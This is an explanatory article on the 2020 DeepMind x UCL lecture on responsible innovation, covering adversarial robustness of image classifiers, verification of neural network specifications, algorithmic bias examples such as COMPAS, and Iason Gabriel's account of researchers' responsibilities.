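# The 2020 DeepMind and UCL lecture on responsible innovation

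## The lecture, its speakers and its central claim

*Responsible Innovation* is the last of the twelve DeepMind x UCL Deep Learning Lectures, a 2020 series by the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at University College London (UCL). Deep learning uses data to train large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The speakers are two DeepMind researchers, the machine learning scientist Chongli Qin and the political philosopher Iason Gabriel. DeepMind posted the recording, which runs a little over 62 minutes, on YouTube on 9 July 2020. According to the lecture's published description, Qin and Gabriel ask what researchers can do to build algorithms that are safe, reliable and robust, and what responsibilities the people who build them have.

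The series began on 3 February 2020 with Graepel's *Introduction to Machine Learning and AI* (2020). Most of the lectures between that one and the twelfth teach methods, such as neural networks for images, for language and for generating new data. The twelfth covers the effects of using those methods outside the laboratory.

Qin studied mathematics and scientific computing at Cambridge and completed a doctorate in bioinformatics. At DeepMind she worked on making neural networks robust to noise and on mathematical frameworks for guaranteeing that a network has a given property. She later co-wrote *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025), independent research from San Francisco on a common way of refining language models. According to MINT's *Iason Gabriel* profile, Gabriel holds an Oxford doctorate in political theory, was a Fellow in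 Politics at St John's College, Oxford, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. He now leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* page.

Qin and Gabriel's slides, *Responsible Innovation & Artificial Intelligence*, have six parts. Qin presents the first three, which cover the ways machine learning fails, what she calls specification-driven machine learning, and the algorithms. These are adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst small changes to its inputs, and verification, which proves that a property holds. Gabriel's three parts cover the ethics of technology, a five-question process for judging a project, and the path ahead.

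### What a classifier computes

Most of Qin's technical material concerns the image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and assigns the picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The network's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine how it gets from pixels to an answer, and training consists in adjusting them. For each picture the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car, and a photograph of a cat produces logits of 2.00, 0.75 and 0.05. The probabilities then come out at about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. (Qin's slides describe logits as the logarithms of the probabilities. That is right up to a constant added to every logit, and such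 a constant has no effect on the softmax.)

Every training picture comes with a label in one-hot form, a 1 for the right class and a 0 for each of the others. For the cat, that is 1, 0, 0. Training also needs a single number for how far the prediction lies from the label, and the usual choice is cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_i y_i \ln p_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the label's entry for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. The label is zero for every class except the true one, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Qin's slide compares a prediction of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 with a label of 1, 0, 0, which gives $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36. The loss would be 0 if the predicted probability for the cat were 1, and 2.30 if it were only 0.1.

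The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each number that feeds into it, meaning how fast the loss rises as that number rises. For the logits, the gradient is the prediction minus the label, which here is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting it from the logits gives 2.30, 0.55 and −0.05. The cat's probability rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. Real training adjusts the parameters instead of editing the logits directly. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the slopes for the parameters, and the training program repeatedly moves each parameter slightly against its slope, across many pictures.

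Backpropagation can also calculate how the loss depends on the pixels. With the parameters held fixed, it shows which small changes to the picture would raise the loss most, and an attacker can use this information.

Cross-entropy on a training set measures only how well a model's answers agree with the labels on the pictures in that set. It does not directly constrain the model's answer on a picture that differs slightly from all of them, or its use of a pattern in the data that happens to predict the label for a bad reason. In a ten-minute talk on the same material, Qin argues that models trained on limited data pick up spurious correlations, and that biased data yield biased models unless the training is designed to prevent it. She uses the term "specification-driven machine learning" for training that enforces required properties, called specifications, whether or not the model would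 learn them from the data. Her slides give five examples: a classifier should withstand adversarial perturbations (small changes chosen to make it answer wrongly), a predictor of physical systems should obey the laws of physics, the colour of a handwritten digit should not affect which digit the model reads, a model trained on sensitive data should protect privacy, and a model should become less certain on inputs unlike its training data.

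### The failures behind the lecture

The first failure that Qin describes in her talk involves a photograph of a panda. A state-of-the-art classifier labels it correctly, but after a change too small to notice, the classifier is almost 100% confident that the picture shows a gibbon. Qin credits the discovery of this effect to the 2013 paper *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. The panda example comes from a later paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, as OpenAI notes in a summary of this research. To fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, they shifted every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The method took little computation, and it also worked on a network of another design, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

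Confusing a panda with a gibbon is harmless, but Qin worries that an attacker can choose which wrong answer the classifier gives, such as a bird or a vehicle, and that a self-driving car might rely on such a classifier. Her next example is "universal" perturbations, single patterns that researchers have found flip a classifier's output more often than not when added to many different images. With these, an attacker might not need to compute a new perturbation for every image, which is hard to do against a moving car.

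Qin describes a failure in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, that can occur without an attacker. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, a study of bias in generated text, compared the model's continuations of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned. Changing "the man worked as" to "the woman worked as", or "the White man" to "the Black man", drastically changed the text and brought out prejudice. Qin shows samples but no rates, so her example shows that the bias exists but not how large it is. She does give figures for a classifier that separates smiling from non-smiling faces. Its accuracy differed by 33% between two groups with different skin tones, and training it on worst-case changes in skin tone instead of imperceptible noise cut the gap to 3.8%.

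Gabriel's examples are about the people algorithms affect. His slides list three faults in training data: people may never have agreed to the use of their data, some groups may hardly appear in it, and it may contain prejudicial associations that tie a group to a stereotype. He then lists criminal justice, access to jobs, image recognition and medical diagnosis as areas where algorithmic bias has appeared, without naming any studies. Gabriel had been more specific in a 2018 essay, *The case for fairer algorithms*, which DeLong (2018) excerpted in *Should-Read*. There he mentions job search tools that offered better-paid work to men, image recognition that worked less well for minorities, and a program used in parole decisions that wrongly marked more black defendants as high risk.

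The best-known investigation of the criminal justice problem is *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. DeepMind (2017) called Angwin's work groundbreaking when it launched its ethics research unit. The reporters obtained the scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low-risk score.

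Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the tool was fair in the sense that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides had a point. Statisticians and computer scientists soon proved that when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, no imperfect score can meet both sides' standards. Somebody has to choose between them, and the mathematics does not settle the choice. Qin says in answer to a question that fairness is not easily defined, so her group assumes a definition from someone who knows more about the subject and trains the network to satisfy it. Her method therefore depends on the kind of judgement that Gabriel's half of the lecture is about.

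### From power to responsibility

Early in the slides, Qin and Gabriel ask, "What are our responsibilities?" Qin's answer is to ensure that neural networks satisfy desirable specifications. Gabriel takes a broader view. He argues that people who design and develop these technologies have a responsibility that comes with their power, because their choices about design and use significantly affect the lives of others.

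In his slides, Gabriel rejects the view that research only produces knowledge and that good and bad enter when somebody applies it. He argues that scientific research is "not value-neutral" because it is a human activity governed by shared norms, and those norms have profound effects. This reasoning is thin, since a defender of neutrality can agree that norms such as honesty and replication govern research and still deny that a learning algorithm favours anyone. Gabriel makes a better argument in the 2018 essay that DeLong excerpted. He writes that data can be complete and correctly coded and still contain the link between gender and pay, or race and incarceration, that past discrimination produced. Withholding race and gender from the model does not fix this, because other items in the data correlate with them and act as proxies. A developer who simply fits the data as well as possible therefore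 builds the old pattern into new decisions.

Two spare slides after the closing "Thank you" give a different example, under the heading that technology can "lock in" value. They refer to Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road building from the 1930s. The political theorist Langdon Winner popularized the story, among students of technology, that Moses had the bridges over his Long Island parkways built too low for buses to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the parkways barred buses anyway. Algorithmic bias supports Gabriel's claim better because it can arise without anyone intending harm.

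He then divides the technologist's responsibility into two parts. The intrinsic part concerns the design of the technology, and covers technical safety and robustness as well as making systems accountable, transparent and fair from the start. The extrinsic part covers the system's intended use, how an organisation deploys it, and the frameworks and institutions that govern it. Qin's specifications belong almost entirely to the intrinsic part. For example, a face recogniser could meet all of them, with equal accuracy for all skin tones, and a government could still use it to track dissidents.

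Gabriel calls taking on both parts "responsible innovation". His slide defines it as a "transparent and iterative process" in which "societal actors and technologists become mutually responsive" to each other's needs, to ensure the ethical and social value of science. The slide cites no source, but the wording closely follows a 2011 definition by René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked on science policy at the European Commission. He defined responsible research and innovation as a "transparent, interactive process" in which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive, with a view to the ethical acceptability, sustainability and societal desirability of innovation and its marketable products. The lecture's version drops sustainability and replaces the marketable products with "scientific endeavour", which shifts the duty from the firm selling a product to the researcher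 at an earlier stage.

One objection to inferring responsibility from power is that researchers may not have power over the harm their work leads to. Somebody who publishes a better way to train image classifiers cannot know or control whether it will be used in a cancer clinic or a missile. David Collingridge described a general form of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change the course of a young technology but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Researchers may also lack the competence to deal with societal impact. A University of Oxford seminar on responsible AI research asked whether they are well placed to do so at all, or should leave it to other people and disciplines.

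The lecture replies by limiting responsibility, stating that "We are responsible for what we can reasonably foresee". This is most naturally read as a standard of care, like the one courts use for negligence. It covers what a careful person in the researcher's position would have foreseen, so never having thought about misuse is no excuse. How much a researcher is responsible for also depends on the work. The builder of a parole tool can foresee wrongful detentions in some detail, while the inventor of a general training method can foresee very little. That seems right, though the slides do not define how much inquiry counts as reasonable, and the standard depends heavily on it. The word "iterative" in the definition helps with the first horn of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of predicting effects, because a repeated process can take in effects that nobody predicted. Mutual responsiveness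 addresses the concern about competence, since it means that technologists are not supposed to work out the ethics alone.

Preventing misuse is harder than foreseeing it, and Qin faced this problem when the moderator asked why she was confident that third parties would use DeepMind's technology according to her principles. She replied that her team's purpose was to put every algorithm DeepMind deploys through specification checks. Pressed on third parties, she said it depended on the application, and returned to specifications and rigorous tests. Her answers addressed how the technology is designed rather than how others would use it. An answer about use would have to come from the rules and institutions around a technology, which no laboratory sets by itself and which the lecture's list of extrinsic responsibilities points to. When asked, Qin did agree that powerful machine learning needs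 regulation, because a classifier can outperform others on the usual measures and still behave in ways nobody expected.

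## Training and testing image classifiers against small changes

The specification that Qin develops in most detail is that a classifier's answer should survive a change to the picture too small to notice. Let $x$ be the picture as a list of pixel values, $\delta$ the change, and $f_i(x;\theta)$ the logit for class $i$ when the network's parameters are $\theta$. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, call a network robust at $x$ if

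$$\arg\max_i f_i(x;\theta) = \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta;\theta) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The classifier's top class must stay the same whenever no pixel value changes by more than the bound $\varepsilon$. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. A bound of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by as much as four units.

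A network that classified every picture as a cat would satisfy this formula. Qin and Gabriel's slides rule this out by also requiring the top class to match the label.

### Why small changes matter

Suppose a classifier computes a score from three inputs, with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and answers "cat" when the score is above zero. A picture scores 0.08, and each input can change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An attacker lowers the score as far as possible by moving each input 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. The score drops by 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10, to −0.02, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

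If each input to a linear score can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible drop in the score is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ are the weights. This drop grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. If all $n$ weights have the same size, the worst change has $n$ times the effect of changing one input, while a change with random signs typically has only about $\sqrt{n}$ times that effect because it mostly cancels out. An ImageNet picture at the common resolution of 224 by 224 has 150,528 values, so the worst change would have nearly 390 times the effect of a typical random change of the same size. This is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail on a chosen pattern. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda example, argued that these networks behave linearly enough for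 the same arithmetic to explain such failures.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each picture with the largest loss that any allowed change can produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\, y, \theta)\right]$$

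Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the label and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. For each batch of pictures, the training program searches for the changes that raise the loss most (the inner maximisation), then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed pictures (the outer minimisation). The adjusted network is vulnerable to different changes, so the program has to search again for the next batch.

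Trying every change is computationally infeasible, as Qin, in *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, points out. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each of which can take up to 17 settings when $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, and the number of combinations has nearly 3,800 digits. Finding the exact worst case is also NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in general. The lecture's substitute is projected gradient ascent:

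1. Start from a random change inside the allowed set.
2. Use backpropagation to find how the loss depends on the pixels, and move the change a short way up that gradient.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. With this kind of bound, that means resetting any entry above $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and any entry below $-\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

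As a formula, with $\eta$ for the step size, the update is $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}(\delta + \eta \nabla_\delta \ell(x+\delta; y, \theta))$. (Qin and colleagues' paper prints a minus sign in place of the plus, which would lower the loss.)

In the three-input example, the quantity to maximise is the negative of the score, the change starts at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, so after two steps the change is −0.10, 0.06 and −0.04 and the score is down to 0.004. A third step would take the first entry to −0.15, but the projection resets it to −0.10. The other two entries move to 0.09 and −0.06, and the score falls to −0.009, which flips the answer. Two more steps produce the worst change.

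The sign-based variant repeats the step behind the panda example, with $\alpha$ for the amount by which every entry moves:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \ell(x+\delta; y, \theta))\big)$$

In the example, one step with $\alpha = 0.1$ reaches the worst change. The loss of a real network curves, so practitioners take several smaller steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255, enough for the search to cross the whole allowed range and turn back. They estimate that each round of this training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

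### Weak tests

The same kind of search is also used for testing. The tester looks for the worst change to each picture in the test set, then measures the share of changed pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This share, called the adversarial accuracy, can only overstate the model's true robustness, because the search may miss a harmful change.

Qin and Gabriel therefore warn in their slides that the figure depends on the choice of test, and tell researchers to look for the test that gives the lowest figure. A test is stronger with more steps, a better optimiser and more random starting points, since a search from one point can get stuck where a search from another would not. They also recommend gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. In their paper, Qin and colleagues also strengthened the test by changing the goal of the search.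 In their strongest test, they searched separately for a change towards each wrong class, and counted the classifier as failing on a picture if any of the searches succeeded.

When asked in her talk whether an attacker could still beat an adversarially trained network, Qin said that testing has to be more rigorous than training. Otherwise, the test may repeat the search used in training and miss the same attacks.

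### Gradient obfuscation

Every step of the inner search needs another pass of backpropagation, so taking fewer steps during training reduces computation. Qin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with one or two steps had an ordinary accuracy of about 84%, but their adversarial accuracy under the strongest test was 0%. Training with four steps raised adversarial accuracy to 45.91%, and using sixteen added only about a quarter of a percentage point.

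The sudden change comes from gradient obfuscation. Training lowers the loss at whatever points the search finds. It can do this by making the classifier correct throughout the neighbourhood of each picture, or by making the loss surface so jagged that a short search stops at an input the model classifies correctly and misses nearby inputs that it gets wrong. When the search is short, both outcomes satisfy the training objective equally well. The slides describe the network as learning "to cheat", though this requires no intent. A tester who uses an equally short search will then report high robustness for a model that has none.

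Qin and colleagues' remedy was to penalise the jaggedness directly. If the loss near a picture were a flat slope, its value after a change $\delta$ would be $\ell(x) + \delta^T\nabla_x\ell(x)$, the original loss plus the rise that the gradient predicts. They measured the largest departure from that prediction within the bound:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^T\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|$$

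Training with one or two steps gave losses on the order of 10, and training with four or more gave losses on the order of 0.1. A cross-entropy loss of 10 is very high, since it means the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.00005.

The measure also limits the damage that an attacker can do. Adding and subtracting the gradient's prediction shows that, for every allowed change,

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^T\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

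If both terms on the right are small, no allowed change can raise the loss much. Their training objective therefore adds both to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^T\nabla_x\ell(x)|\right]$$

$\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the change for which the flat approximation is worst, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of each penalty. Training still has to search for $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$, but a short search is enough. With two steps and only the first penalty, a CIFAR-10 network reached 44.50% under the strongest test, where ordinary adversarial training with two steps had scored zero.

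The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results for one network design, Wide-ResNet-40-8, with a smooth activation function called softplus. TRADES is a rival method that explicitly balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Unchanged pictures | Weak test | Strong test | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
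| Local linearization | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training performs best of the three methods under the weak test but worst under the strongest. Its loss of eight points suggests that some obfuscation remains even in carefully trained models.

On ImageNet at 4/255, local linearization reached an adversarial accuracy of 47.00%, compared with 39.70% for adversarial training. It took 7 hours on 128 of Google's machine learning chips instead of 36, because it needed two search steps instead of thirty. These scores were less strictly tested than the CIFAR-10 ones. The strongest test required looping over 1,000 classes, which the researchers estimated would take up to several days on 50 graphics processors, so they left it out and used only the first 1,000 test pictures.

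### Where image robustness stands in 2026

An outside check by RobustBench, a public leaderboard, supports the CIFAR-10 result. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists any lower score that a tailored attack achieves. Qin and colleagues' model scores 52.84%, almost exactly what they reported. Other published defences scored much lower, including one from the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision at 0.28% and one from the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations at 0.26%. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers have broken more than 50 defences from leading venues with attacks designed for each one.

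In *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally exclude defences that rely on randomness, vanishing gradients or an optimisation loop inside the model, because these often hinder the search for inputs that fool the classifier without removing those inputs. A fixed test can still miss some of these inputs. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack cut the score to 73.10%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that flaws in the attack programs themselves may invalidate the robustness claims based on them. Weak tests are an even more pressing problem for language models, since *Position* (2025) argues that these models' robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate.

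In April 2026, Qin and colleagues' model ranked 69th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The top model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71%. The best ImageNet model in the documentation reaches 78.62% and 59.68%. Undefended models score zero under attack on both datasets, so this is progress, but changes that are supposed to be imperceptible still lower the best defended models' accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Qin's remark in her talk that nobody had found a classifier that handles such changes completely is still true.

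Defended models are also less accurate on unchanged pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench models with models trained in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, the average defended model published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of the time. For 2024, the gap was just under 14 points. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because many record-setting ordinary models also have better designs or more data. Against ordinary models of the same design, the average gap on ImageNet was 8.5 points, though the ordinary models were trained with an older recipe and a modern one would probably widen it. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the average gap was 14 points where Bunzel could match the design exactly. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled, since Bunzel found no model there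 newer than 2024. Researchers' move to language models may explain part of that.

The computation required may explain more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching human performance with present methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That figure deserves little trust because it comes from extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude, but it suggests that scale alone will not solve the problem.

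### Whether small changes are the right target

The same work also gives reason to doubt the specification. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. A change within the 8/255 bound can evidently make a blurry horse look like something else, and a classifier that still answers "horse" is then wrong. Qin and colleagues had noticed something similar on ImageNet at 16/255, where every method scored below 8% and the attacked pictures seemed to contain parts of other objects. They doubted that the bound still made sense.

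A broader objection is that few real failures come from this kind of change. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot adjust every pixel the camera records, and most errors involve no attacker. Training against small changes can also make ordinary failures more common. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

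They reply that fog is an exception and that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Their tables support this for CIFAR-10, where three models trained against small changes to every pixel score between 76.8% and 82.8% on corrupted pictures, compared with 73.5% for the undefended model. But the benefit does not carry over reliably. The one comparable ImageNet model they list scores 36.1%, slightly below the 39.5% of an undefended one. They also point to other uses for robust models, such as interpretability and transfer to new tasks.

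In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious defence of robust models, that they classify pictures more as people do. They generated 1,008 pictures, each tuned so that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed about it, and asked sixty people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of them agrees with any given choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness and agreement with human categories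 are separate properties, and that researchers should test for both.

The remaining case for studying small changes is mostly methodological. The specification fits on one line, and nobody disputes the right answer for most pictures, so a failure to meet it is hard to explain away. Researchers who cannot enforce this requirement have little reason to expect success with vaguer ones. Qin makes no larger claim for this requirement in her talk. She says that metrics will always be flawed, and describes progress as a cycle in which researchers find a property the metric missed, add it, retrain and discover the next one.

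## Proving that a network meets a specification

A search for bad inputs can show that a network violates a specification, but it cannot prove that the network meets one. If the search finds a change that makes a classifier label a cat as a car, the classifier violates the specification. If it finds nothing, there may be no bad input, or the search may have missed one, as happens under gradient obfuscation. Verification means proving that no input in a stated set makes the network violate the specification.

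Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, state the problem as

$$F(x, y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{in}}, \text{ where } y = f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the set of inputs that the proof must cover, and $F$ is a function that is positive when the network breaks the requirement. For robustness, $\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{in}}$ contains every picture within the bound around a given photograph of a cat, and $F$ is a wrong class's logit minus the cat logit.

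### Complete and incomplete methods

Qin and Gabriel distinguish between complete and incomplete methods in their slides. Given enough time, a complete method always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete method may find neither, but any proof it finds is a guarantee.

Complete methods usually exploit a function called ReLU, which many networks apply at each hidden unit. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Fixing which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero) reduces the whole network to a linear function, whose worst case is easy to calculate. A complete method can work through every combination, but 300 units have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ of them. Practical tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but the problem is NP-hard and the worst cases are still slow. Qin and colleagues reported in 2019 that complete methods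 had not scaled past a few thousand parameters, while incomplete ones could handle several hundred thousand.

Incomplete methods gain speed by replacing the exact set of outputs a network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If no output in the larger set violates the specification, the network meets it. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output.

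### A worked example with interval bounds

The simplest incomplete method carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, each of which can vary by 0.1 in either direction, and with

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$$

The specification is that $y$ stays positive. Since $x_1$ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and $x_2$ in [0.4, 0.6], both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lie in [0.3, 0.7]. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the hidden units have the same range. The lowest possible $y$ then seems to be 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest 0.7. Because this range includes negative numbers, it doesn't prove that $y$ stays positive.

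Yet the specification holds. Both units are always on, so the formulas can be substituted directly:

$$y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 - 2x_2$$

This lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The interval method failed because it treats the hidden units as independent. The first unit falls to 0.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.9, and the second reaches 0.7 only when $x_1$ is 1.1, so the two cannot happen together. With a variation of 0.05, each hidden unit lies in [0.4, 0.6], the bound on $y$ is [0.1, 0.5], and the interval method succeeds.

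It can also succeed at 0.1 if the range of $x_1$ is split into four pieces of width 0.05. The lower bound on each piece is then 0.05, and the four proofs together cover the whole range. Two pieces are not enough, because the bound is then exactly zero. Branch and bound repeats this kind of split wherever the bounds are too loose. This can turn an incomplete method into a complete one, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

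Another remedy is to carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain numbers. In this example, $x_1$ then cancels and the bound becomes exact. Errors return when a unit's input could be positive or negative. For an input between −1 and 1, the usual relaxation allows any output between the ReLU curve and the straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, it allows outputs up to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

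### Meaning, physics and sums

The robustness requirement compares two logits, so it is linear in the network's outputs. Many other requirements are not linear, and Qin and colleagues extended verification to three of them.

Semantic consistency allows small mistakes but not absurd ones. If $d(i,j)$ measures how far apart the meanings of classes $i$ and $j$ are, the expected distance from the true class $i$ must stay below a threshold:

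$$\sum_j d(i,j)\,P(j \mid x) \le \epsilon$$

Suppose the distance from cat to dog is 0.1, the distance from cat to car is 1, and the threshold is 0.23. A network that gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for car scores 0.18 and passes, even though its top answer is dog. A network that gives the same photograph 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for car scores 0.3 and fails, despite correctly choosing cat.

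The physics specification concerns a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum with friction. The pendulum can only lose energy, so the predicted state must never have more energy than the current one. The third specification limits the expected error in the total when a system reads handwritten digits and adds them up.

Their method bounds every layer, then encloses the network and the specification in a convex set, a shape without dents or holes. For the exponentials in the softmax, for example, it allows any value between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. The method then searches the set for the largest value of $F$. Because the set is convex, the search cannot get stuck at a merely local peak, so it finds the true maximum for the set. If that maximum is below zero, the specification holds.

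To see how often the method fails to prove a specification that holds, they compared the share of test examples it could prove with the share on which a gradient search found no violation. The share that actually meets the specification lies between the two. For semantic consistency on CIFAR-10, the gap was under 0.9 percentage points for changes up to 6/255. For sums of two digits, it was under 1.5 points at 2/255 but about 13 points at 6/255, probably because multiplying probabilities loosens the bounds.

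The pendulum has only three state variables, so they could also check a fine grid of more than 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, 73.98% of test examples passed the grid check, and the convex method verified 70.00%. At 0.06 the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points, though the convex method ran about ten times faster. The grid check can't guarantee that the specification holds between grid points, although they call it exhaustive.

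A comparison of two pendulum models suggests that verification can reveal differences that predictive accuracy misses. The models had similar accuracy, but one was trained with an extra penalty for breaking the energy rule. At a radius of 0.06, the method verified 64.16% of examples for that model and 34.53% for the other. Over 200 predicted steps, the more verifiable model's pendulum followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the other model's pendulum kept swinging. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

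### Irrelevant features and the skin-tone result

The lecture's list also includes changes that should not affect the answer, such as the colour of a digit. For these, the evidence comes from training rather than proof. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) used an image generator that separates coarse features, such as the pose of a face, from fine ones, such as its colouring. They adapted adversarial training to allow changes to the fine features. For each training picture, they searched for the fine features that raised the classifier's loss most, then trained on the result.

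Searching for worst-case variations matters most when some variations are rare. In one test with red, green and blue digits, the generator had learned from data in which 99.9% of the digits were red. On digits with evenly balanced colours, training on random variations gave 53.56% accuracy, and training on worst-case variations gave 85.00%. When the generator's data was also balanced, random variations did slightly better. On photographs of faces, the worst-case method raised a smile detector's accuracy from 90.22% to 92.29%. When Gowal and colleagues searched for a misleading variant of each test face, accuracy was 18.60% for the ordinary detector and 74.55% for theirs. Their detector still failed on about a quarter of the faces, and a stronger search might find more failures.

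This work is probably the basis for Qin's report that the accuracy gap between skin-tone groups fell from 33% to 3.8%. The method matches her description, and the paper names skin tone as one of the variations, but it reports no accuracy by skin-tone group, so the link is an inference. Qin does not give either group's accuracy, so the gap may have shrunk because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse. Her figure was measured after training and does not prove that changing skin tone can never alter the detector's output.

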